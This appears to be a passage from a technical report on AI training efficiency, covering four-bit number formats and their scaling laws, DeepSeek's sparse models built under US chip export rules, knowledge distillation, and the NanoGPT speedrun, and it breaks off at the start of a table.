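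Loss falls so slowly with extra training that closing a gap of around 1% can take many more tokens. Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4 allows a rough estimate of how many. On a model with 8 billion parameters, MXFP4 ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's and NVFP4 about 1.5% above, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more training. The increase is probably larger for bigger runs, in which each extra token helps less.

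### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of larger ones. Kumar and colleagues fitted theirs to about 465 runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters, and checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion:

L = A · N_eff^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other letters are fitted constants. A model with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model with N_eff parameters. Rounding the weights, rounding the activations, and rounding the keys and values in attention each reduce capacity by about the same factor, so the formula cubes that factor.

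Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits pays for twice as many parameters. Kumar and colleagues found that the best trade is at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the budget, unless the size of the model is fixed in advance. A γ of about 3.9 gives that optimum and these approximate results for a fixed budget and a fixed number of tokens:

| Bits | Share of parameters that is effective | Parameters for the same cost | Effective parameters |
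|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 66% | 2 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 26% | 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 6% | 8 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1% | 16 | 0.19 |

This law implies that four-bit training is hardly better than 16-bit training. It also predicts that Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model would perform like a 3-billion-parameter model when trained in four bits and like an 8-billion-parameter model when trained in eight, but the two versions scored almost the same on most tests. Kumar and colleagues fitted the law's constants to integer formats and warned that changes to the training recipe could close much of the gap, as block scales and Hadamard transforms probably have.

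A newer law, from *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026), adds a penalty that neither a bigger model nor more data can remove. Either can make up for rounding if it only shrinks the effective model. The paper illustrates the added penalty with a single weight whose best value is 0.25, in a system that can only use whole numbers. Training pushes the weight up when it rounds to 0 and down when it rounds to 1. The weight therefore keeps crossing 0.5 and spends about a quarter of its time rounded to 1, although staying at 0 would be better, and longer training does not help.

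In tests on a model with 430 million parameters, the best recipe that used four bits throughout ended with a loss 1.07% higher than BF16. Most of that gap came from rounding in the forward pass. The paper's scaling law predicts that larger budgets call for more bits, because the fixed penalty matters more as the rest of the loss shrinks. The law predicted the loss of held-out runs better than earlier laws did, with up to 11 times less squared error.

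Still, their largest model had 0.9 billion parameters and trained on 36 billion tokens, well short of the 150 billion at which Agrusa and colleagues saw the ranking of recipes stabilize. Nvidia's gaps have also shrunk as its models have grown, which is compatible with a fixed penalty only if that penalty is small.

### One or two bits per weight

Some researchers have trained models whose weights have only two or three possible values. A weight with three possible values, such as −1, 0 and 1, needs about 1.58 bits. The evidence for these models is thinner than for four-bit models. The scaling law in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also treats using fewer bits per weight as reducing a model's effective size. It is based on models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters trained on 8 to 50 billion tokens, far less than in Nvidia's runs.

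The poor figures for this approach in the lowest rows of the table above are extrapolations, since Kumar and colleagues tested nothing below three bits. They also apply only when activations get the same few bits as weights. If only the weights are short, the formula no longer has a cube, and capacity falls more slowly than memory use. Very short weights may therefore suit a phone or a laptop, where memory is scarce, even though Kumar and colleagues expect that training with fewer than four bits throughout would need models more than four times as large.

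In any case, further cuts in precision save less memory. Reducing a 70-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 bits to four saves 105 GB, but going from four bits to one saves only another 26 GB. Block scales also limit the savings, because an eight-bit scale for every 16 weights raises the storage for a one-bit weight to 1.5 bits.

### How much of the gain belongs to the chip

Four-bit multiplication is fast only on chips with circuits for it. According to Nvidia, the peak four-bit speed of its Blackwell chips is four times the BF16 speed on the GB200 and six times on the newer GB300. The H100 and H800 have eight-bit circuits but no four-bit floating-point ones. They can store four-bit numbers but have to expand them before multiplying.

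The same improvement can therefore be counted twice. Someone who compares chips by their fastest advertised speed credits the fourfold gain to hardware, and someone who studies training methods may credit it to four-bit training. Epoch AI's measure mostly avoids this because it adjusts for how many bits each number uses. It counts the GB200's fourfold speed as no gain and the GB300's sixfold speed as a 1.5-fold gain.

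Actual training runs gain much less than the peak suggests. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a small language model was about 20% faster end to end with NVFP4 than with BF16. If four-bit multiplication were four times as fast, that gain would require moving only the work that took 22% of the original running time to four bits. Many operations stay in 16 or 32 bits, and rounding and rescaling also take time. Large models spend more of their time on big multiplications and probably gain more.

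A 20% speedup does not make up for a 1% gap in loss if closing the gap takes 36% more tokens. *Dory1.0-4B* switched to BF16 after 4.5 trillion of a planned 6 trillion tokens, and Nvidia's 2025 study recommends a late switch like this where the lowest loss matters. The switch closes much of the gap but gives up the speedup for the rest of the run.

### What would remain without new chips

If no new chips arrived, people who run models would keep most of the benefit of four-bit numbers. Shorter weights take up less memory and give any chip less data to read, even one that expands them to 16 bits before multiplying. The speedup is greatest when a model serves one user or a few. With many users at once, the chip reads each weight once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

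If hardware stalled, the options for training would depend on which chips people already owned. Owners of H100s could use eight-bit recipes like DeepSeek's, which show that a good kernel can work around some of a chip's defects. Owners of Blackwell chips could try to raise a 20% gain toward a fourfold one by moving more layers to four bits without divergence and by spending less time on rounding. A stall would reward efficiency gains like these, and the recipes don't depend on what the model is learning about.

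These gains would run out during a long stall, however. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for price-performance, a fourfold gain equals about three and a half years of hardware progress, and a 20% gain about five months. Engineers can make each gain only once, and halving a 16-bit number four times leaves a single bit.

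## DeepSeek: sparse models built on restricted chips

DeepSeek designed its eight-bit recipe for the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China because American export rules barred the sale of its best chip there. The company has released some of the strongest open models while working under these rules. Its work is something like a natural experiment in scarcity, since its published designs show what one group of engineers did when they could not freely buy better hardware.

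### What the export rules withheld

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then offered Chinese buyers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Inside a server, these links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. In 2023 Washington banned the H800 as well. It also stopped Chinese firms from ordering top Nvidia chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Firms could still use the H800s they had, and many began renting chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia.

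In 2025 the ban expanded to cover the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to CNA's *Trump’s new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei’s secretive Ascend AI chips*. President Trump later allowed sales of the stronger H200, but these met resistance in Washington and Beijing, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. The article also cites two unnamed industry sources who said DeepSeek had trained its 2026 model, V4, on Nvidia chips. It was unclear how the company got access to them.

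Renting computing power abroad has since become much harder. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing providers need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* also mentions a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

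DeepSeek has been training its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a weaker source, relays a report that Huawei engineers have been working in DeepSeek's offices and says DeepSeek aims to deploy more than 160,000 Huawei chips.

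### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks usually hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks, called experts, in place of each feed-forward network, and it uses only a few of them for each token.

In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers work this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each has 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that every token uses. A token goes through four steps:

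1. The router multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a learned list of the same length for each expert, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight experts and the shared expert each process the token.
4. The layer multiplies the eight outputs by their scores, scaled to add up to one, and adds everything together.

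Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 parameters, or 44 million in all. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts hold 656 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. A single token uses only nine experts per layer, which total 23 billion parameters, plus about 14 billion in attention and other parts that every token passes through, for 37 billion active parameters.

The experts are on different chips, so if too many tokens go to the same expert, its chip falls behind and the others wait. The router can also keep choosing the same few experts, so the rest learn little. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training error, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relies mainly on a bias for each expert, which the router adds to that expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts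 by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount.

Suppose a router picks two of four experts. Expert A has been overloaded for 500 steps, so its bias is −0.5, while the other experts' biases are still 0.

| Expert | Score | Weight without bias | Score plus bias | Weight with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.4 | – |
| B | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.45 |
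| D | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – |

The token now goes to B and C. Their weights still come from the original scores, because the bias affects only which experts run.

### Eighteen times less arithmetic, about twice the efficiency

Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have needed 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 18 times as many. DeepSeek's main training run took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same speed, the dense model would have taken more than two and a half years.

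The compute-equivalent gain from mixture of experts is much smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at a factor of two or less, a figure taken from earlier studies because the technique is hard to test at small scale. One of those studies found slightly less than two, and another suggested substantially less.

The factor of 18 is larger than the factor of two because it compares V3 with a dense model of 671 billion parameters, which would perform better than V3. The factor of two compares models that perform equally well. If it applies to V3, a dense model with about 74 billion parameters, trained on the same tokens, would match V3 but take twice as much compute to train.

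That smaller dense model would also need a ninth of the memory. At one byte per parameter, it takes 74 GB and fits on a single 80 GB H800, while V3 takes 671 GB and needs at least nine. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic by using more memory. That is a good trade when arithmetic is scarce, but a worse one when memory prices multiply, as they did in 2026.

The factor of two may be too low for recent models, because Gundlach and colleagues leave out newer methods of choosing the number of experts, and the benefits of those methods might grow with scale. V3 outperformed the other open models that DeepSeek tested, including Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta that does about 11 times as much arithmetic per token. But the two companies used different data and training methods, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the experts.

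### Compressing the memory of earlier tokens

When a model writes text, each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Programs store these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a 128-number key and a 128-number value, so ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. At two bytes per number, that is 4 MB per token across the whole model, or 512 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest DeepSeek prepared V3 to handle.

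V3 uses multi-head latent attention instead. For each token, a learned table condenses the layer's input into a list of 512 numbers, and other learned tables turn this list into keys and values for all the heads. The cache holds only this list and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position. This shrinks the long text's cache from 512 GB to 9 GB, and DeepSeek reports that quality stays comparable to ordinary attention. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a smaller saving, up to 93.3%, probably because its baseline model already shared keys and values among heads.

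Even with a smaller cache, each new token must attend to just as many earlier tokens. V3.2 reduced that number with sparse attention. A small network called the lightning indexer, which needs little compute, scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention calculation uses only those with the highest scores. The indexer learns which tokens matter, so programmers don't have to write rules for choosing them.

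### What V4 changed

V4 also compresses the text itself. Latent attention keeps a short entry for every token, whereas V4 merges several tokens into one entry, a distinction that *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), most layers alternate between two methods:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry. A text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries, from which an indexer picks 1,024 in the larger model, V4-Pro.
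- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. The same text becomes about 7,800 entries, and the layer uses all of them.

Both methods also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since merging would blur the details of the current sentence.

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much cache. DeepSeek counts FLOPs in eight-bit equivalents, so part of the reduction in arithmetic comes from using numbers with fewer bits. On short texts, V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, because it has more active parameters and can save little computation on attention.

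The compression may reduce accuracy. On MRCR, a test of finding specific passages in long texts, V4-Pro's results are stable up to 128,000 tokens and then get worse. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9 but ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3. The models differ in many ways, so these scores do not show how much of the decline comes from compression.

A later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shares cache entries between layers and stores them in four bits. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a million tokens fit in less than 1 GB, compared with 70 GB using V3's method. The model also skips much of the second half of its layers for most of the prompt, so it uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text. Lengthening the text from about 4,000 tokens to a million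 increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

DeepSeek's models have also become sparser. The last column below is calculated at six FLOPs per active parameter per token, which leaves out the compute for attention scores.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total / active | Training tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18.1 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
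| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 21.8 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 32.7 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 34.5 | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and code, with less than half the training computation. DeepSeek attributes part of this gain to better data, so the architecture does not explain all of it. The total parameter count for V4.1-Flash omits 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory.

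### Working around slow links

A mixture of experts sends a lot of data between chips, and the H800 had limited bandwidth for this. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data had to travel to the chips with its chosen experts and back in every layer. Without special measures, V3 would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation.

Links between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 for links inside a server. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to sending each token to experts in at most four servers. The program sends the token once to each of those servers, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. It also sends data to the experts as eight-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the traffic.

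DeepSeek then hid most of the remaining delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one batch of data with the backward pass of another, so the chip computes for one while data for the other is in transit. This required custom code that set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processors for communication. DeepSeek considered that wasteful and asked chip makers for separate hardware to handle it.

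By the training formula, each H800 still averaged only about 340 trillion FLOPs a second. That is roughly a third of an H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, even though most of the multiplications used faster 8-bit numbers, so the engineers had plenty of room to improve.

For V4, DeepSeek split the experts into smaller groups, so that chips can compute one group while the data for the next is still arriving. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than code without this overlap, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek calculated that in V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion FLOPs per second of computation. Links faster than this ratio requires bring little benefit, and the company advises chip designers to aim for it.

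### What scarcity rewarded

These techniques are all efficiency engineering by the two-part test. Mixture of experts and the new forms of attention are method changes, and DualPipe is an implementation change. None contains facts about mathematics, law or grammar. V3's router selects experts for each token in every layer, and no engineer assigns subjects to the experts, although *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes them as "one for maths, one for coding".

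V4's window of 128 recent tokens comes closest to a built-in assumption. DeepSeek justifies it by saying that nearby tokens usually matter more in language. Like the assumption behind convolution, this one holds for many other kinds of data, and the model can still attend to distant text.

DeepSeek did divide the work by subject later in training. It trained separate versions of V4 for areas such as mathematics and coding, with rewards suited to each, and then trained a single model to imitate them. People had to choose the areas and decide how to recognise a good answer, but they did not write down how to find one.

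It is harder to show that scarcity caused these choices. Google used a mixture of experts in its GShard translation model in 2020, two years before the first export rules, and Nvidia, which has plenty of chips, uses one in Nemotron 3 Super. Laboratories with plenty of hardware also benefit from more efficient training, because they can use the compute they save to train a bigger model. The communication work is more closely connected to the export rules, since DeepSeek designed the four-server limit around the link speeds of its own cluster. But slow links between servers hinder anyone who spreads experts over many chips.

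The widely cited cost of V3, $5.576 million, is also a poor guide to how cheaply a laboratory can operate when chips are scarce. The figure is 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier research and test runs, and it is not what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. At the same rent, keeping the 2,048 chips for a full year would cost about $36 million, before salaries.

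DeepSeek did not face a price stall either, since chips kept improving elsewhere and Chinese companies could rent some of them. Training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on computation might lead researchers to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups do now. Because DeepSeek's runs were still growing, they are poor evidence of what would happen under such a limit.

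DeepSeek's example is also subject to selection bias, because people study it for its success and pay less attention to companies that fared worse under the same rules. Even successful laboratories seem to need more chips as well as better methods. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

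## Distillation: small models trained on the outputs of large ones

DeepSeek used a technique called distillation when it trained a single V4 model to imitate its specialist versions. In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher, either alongside or instead of text and labels that people produced. The student is usually much smaller than the teacher, so it is cheaper to run.

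### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A network that labels pictures computes a score z for each possible label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In distillation, the program first divides every score by a number T, called the temperature:

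pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher processes a photograph of a car and produces scores of 4 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot".

| Label | Score | Human label | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The student can learn from the human label only that the picture shows a car, while the teacher's smaller probabilities also show that this car looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. But a confident teacher may give a wrong label a probability of one in a million, which has almost no effect on training. Raising the temperature gives the wrong labels more weight, increasing their combined share in the example from 13% to 33%.

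The student's training loss combines the two kinds of target:

L = (1 − λ) · L_label + λ · T² · L_teacher

L_label = −log q(correct label)

L_teacher = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The program computes L_teacher with both models at temperature T, and L_label with the student at temperature 1. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. Raising the temperature to T shrinks the adjustments from L_teacher by a factor of about T², so multiplying L_teacher by T² keeps the balance roughly the same. The finished student runs at temperature 1.

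Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The 146 is a weak baseline because that network had none of the usual safeguards against memorizing its training data.

In a more striking second experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its tendency to choose that label too rarely. It could learn about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits.

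### Learning from generated text

For a language model, the possible labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Distilling the full probabilities requires running the teacher on all of the student's training text and having access to the teacher's scores. A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them like any other text. This loses the probabilities of the tokens the teacher did not choose, but it works with any model whose answers a developer can collect.

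DeepSeek did this with R1, a model it had made from V3 by reinforcement learning. In such training, the model attempts problems and a program rewards attempts that reach the right answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and trained six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students themselves. The table gives their scores, in percent, on two mathematics tests (AIME 2024 and the easier MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

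| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
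| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored lower than the distilled model of the same size on all four tests, by more than 25 points on AIME.

That comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher. R1 got its ability from reinforcement learning on V3, which is far larger than any of the students. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their answers grew longer and more repetitive without meaningful improvement on AIME. Small models could apparently copy long chains of reasoning that they had trouble discovering on their own. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base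 models and more reinforcement learning.

### Correcting the student's own text

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that this method will need much less computation than reinforcement learning, because it gives a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole attempt.

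The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on text from teacher models and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the training of the teacher.

V4, a stronger model from 2026, depends on this method and had more than ten specialist models as teachers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, earlier projects had mostly compared the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the token the student wrote, but DeepSeek used the teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that distilling from the specialists avoids the loss of quality that often results from averaging their parameters or from reinforcement learning on all the subjects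 at once. DeepSeek used distillation here to combine the specialists' abilities rather than to make a smaller model.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models made from a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1. The developers repeatedly pruned the model, removing some of its layers or parameters, and then distilled the original into what was left. They say this takes far less computation than training each small model from scratch.

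### When distillation saves computation

Whether distillation is really cheaper depends on who pays for the teacher. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. At six FLOPs per parameter per token for training and two for running a model, the work comes to:

| Work | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²¹ |
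| Running the teacher on the student's tokens | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²¹ |

If the teacher already exists, distillation takes 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, enough to train the student in the ordinary way on about 330 billion tokens. If the developer also has to train the teacher, the total compute would be enough for ordinary training on about 1.3 trillion tokens. A developer who stores the teacher's outputs can reuse them for many students, which reduces the compute per student.

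In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the loss from distillation with the loss from ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When a teacher already existed, distillation gave the lower loss until ordinary training caught up, at a compute budget that was higher for larger students. When they counted the compute needed to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training always gave the lower loss.

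A comparison of pruned models in *Small LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens, cut to half its parameters by removing layers, and then trained on another 50 billion. Its loss was 2.54, compared with 2.64 for a model of the final size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. But a model of that size trained from scratch on all 250 billion reached 2.49 with less computation, because the pruned model had been twice as large for most of its training.

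A better teacher can also produce a worse student. The scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues has this form:

L_S = L_T + G · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N the student's parameters and D the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. G is a longer expression that increases as the teacher's loss falls relative to the loss the student could reach by itself. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, because it is harder for the student to imitate. In an invented example, lowering the teacher's loss from 2.5 to 2.3 might widen the gap between teacher and student from 0.2 to 0.5, raising the student's loss from 2.7 to 2.8.

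A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also finds this, and finds that a weak teacher can help a stronger student. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as hard to imitate as a large one. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes adding an intermediate teacher about half the size of the large one.

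These laws predict loss on ordinary web text, which may be a poor guide to reasoning ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a model that had half its layers removed and was then distilled from the original on about 94 billion tokens. The smaller model kept only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test. Its developers got better results after further training on selected mathematics and code, so distillation may need carefully chosen examples.

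### The falling price of fixed performance

Distillation could help explain why a given level of ability has become cheaper to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a model of a given ability on a whole benchmark fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of that fall came from better chips and from competition that cut profit margins.

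To separate these causes, they looked at open models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, the price for open models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a factor of 3.2, and a mathematics benchmark gave almost the same result. They attribute this roughly threefold yearly fall to algorithmic progress, in which they include distillation, mixture of experts and better training data.

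The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval on GPQA of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Across all open models, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA score did not clearly fall.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation mainly explains the threefold fall. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach scores that previously required a large model. Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and is far from an expert.

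The price data fit his proposal but do not establish it. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest GPQA scores and by only 1.7 for the lowest, which makes sense if distillation matters most for abilities that only large models had until recently. But Gundlach and colleagues mention mixture of experts as another possible cause. High early profit margins could also explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it, because open models show a similar pattern.

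A researcher could test the proposal by grouping open models by whether they learned from a stronger model, then fitting a price trend to each group. If Byrnes is right, prices should fall much more slowly among the models that didn't. The sample would be small, since the GPQA trend for open models is based on 35 price records. The models would also be hard to sort, because many developers disclose little about their data and web text now includes plenty of AI output.

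Training the same small model three times on the same budget would give a clearer answer. One run would use no teacher, one the best teacher of a year ago, and one the best current teacher. The difference between the last two would show how much a year of improvement in teachers helps the student. The test should count the cost of a whole answer, because distilled reasoning models may write long ones. On a set of competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem and GPT-4o 711, so a student that learned to write answers as long as R1's could be expensive to run even at a low price per token.

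### Distillation in a stall

A hardware stall would make distillation more attractive at first. Developers could use existing teachers, which saves the most computation, and small students would let the same chips serve more people. But distillation spreads ability that a large training run has already produced. Once small models had learned what they could from the best teachers, their gains would slow unless the teachers improved. Companies could still train better teachers by spending more if only price-performance were flat, but if total computation were flat, they would need other improvements in method or data.

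Progress might not stop entirely, because a teacher does not have to be a larger model. Byrnes notes that developers also distil models that spend longer on a problem into models that spend less time. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was trained partly on its own predictions. But running a teacher for longer takes more computation, and it is unclear how many times developers could repeat the process before the gains ran out.

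### Specialists without written rules

Distillation is efficiency engineering by the two-part test, because it is a change of method and the same loss function works for digits, speech and text. Yet it can produce a small system that is good at one subject, which may look like the product of knowledge engineering. R1's smallest student, for example, beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but trails it on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. As with V4's specialists, nobody wrote down methods for solving the problems. *When Smaller Wins* (2026) describes a much narrower case, small distilled networks that predict battery condition on devices with little computing power.

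Sometimes a program chooses the specialties. Hinton and colleagues had a general picture-labelling network that often confused similar labels. They used a program to group the labels that the network tended to predict together. One group contained types of bridge, and another contained models of car. They then trained a copy of the network for each group, with half its examples from that group and half from everything else.

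If a hardware stall led companies to replace large general models with small specialized ones, this would be poor evidence that human expertise had become more important again, because the small models might have learned everything from a general model, including traits that nobody meant to pass on.

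## The NanoGPT speedrun: two years of progress on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a small language model in the least time on eight H100s. The chips, the collection of training text and the required accuracy have stayed the same, so the contest is better evidence of how far better methods can go alone than FlashAttention, four-bit training or DeepSeek's sparse models. Engineers developed those while chips were still improving.

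The contest's repository, *modded nanogpt*, sets a goal of 3.28 validation loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Validation loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it did not train on. At 3.28, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. His program, llm.c, took 45 minutes to reach it.

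Contributors can make each training step faster, or they can make the model learn more per step so that it needs fewer steps. In spring 2026, for example, the record program trained for 1,440 steps. Cutting this to 1,410 left the average loss at 3.283, just too high to qualify. A small change to attention lowered the loss to 3.279, so the shorter run qualified and saved about 0.6 seconds. The change subtracts part of a token's own value from each attention head's output, because the network already receives that value by another route.

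### Where the ideas came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified each record by where its main idea came from and how obvious it was. An AI programming tool helped with the classification, which depends a good deal on judgement.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Speedup | Share of the total |
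|---|---|---|---|
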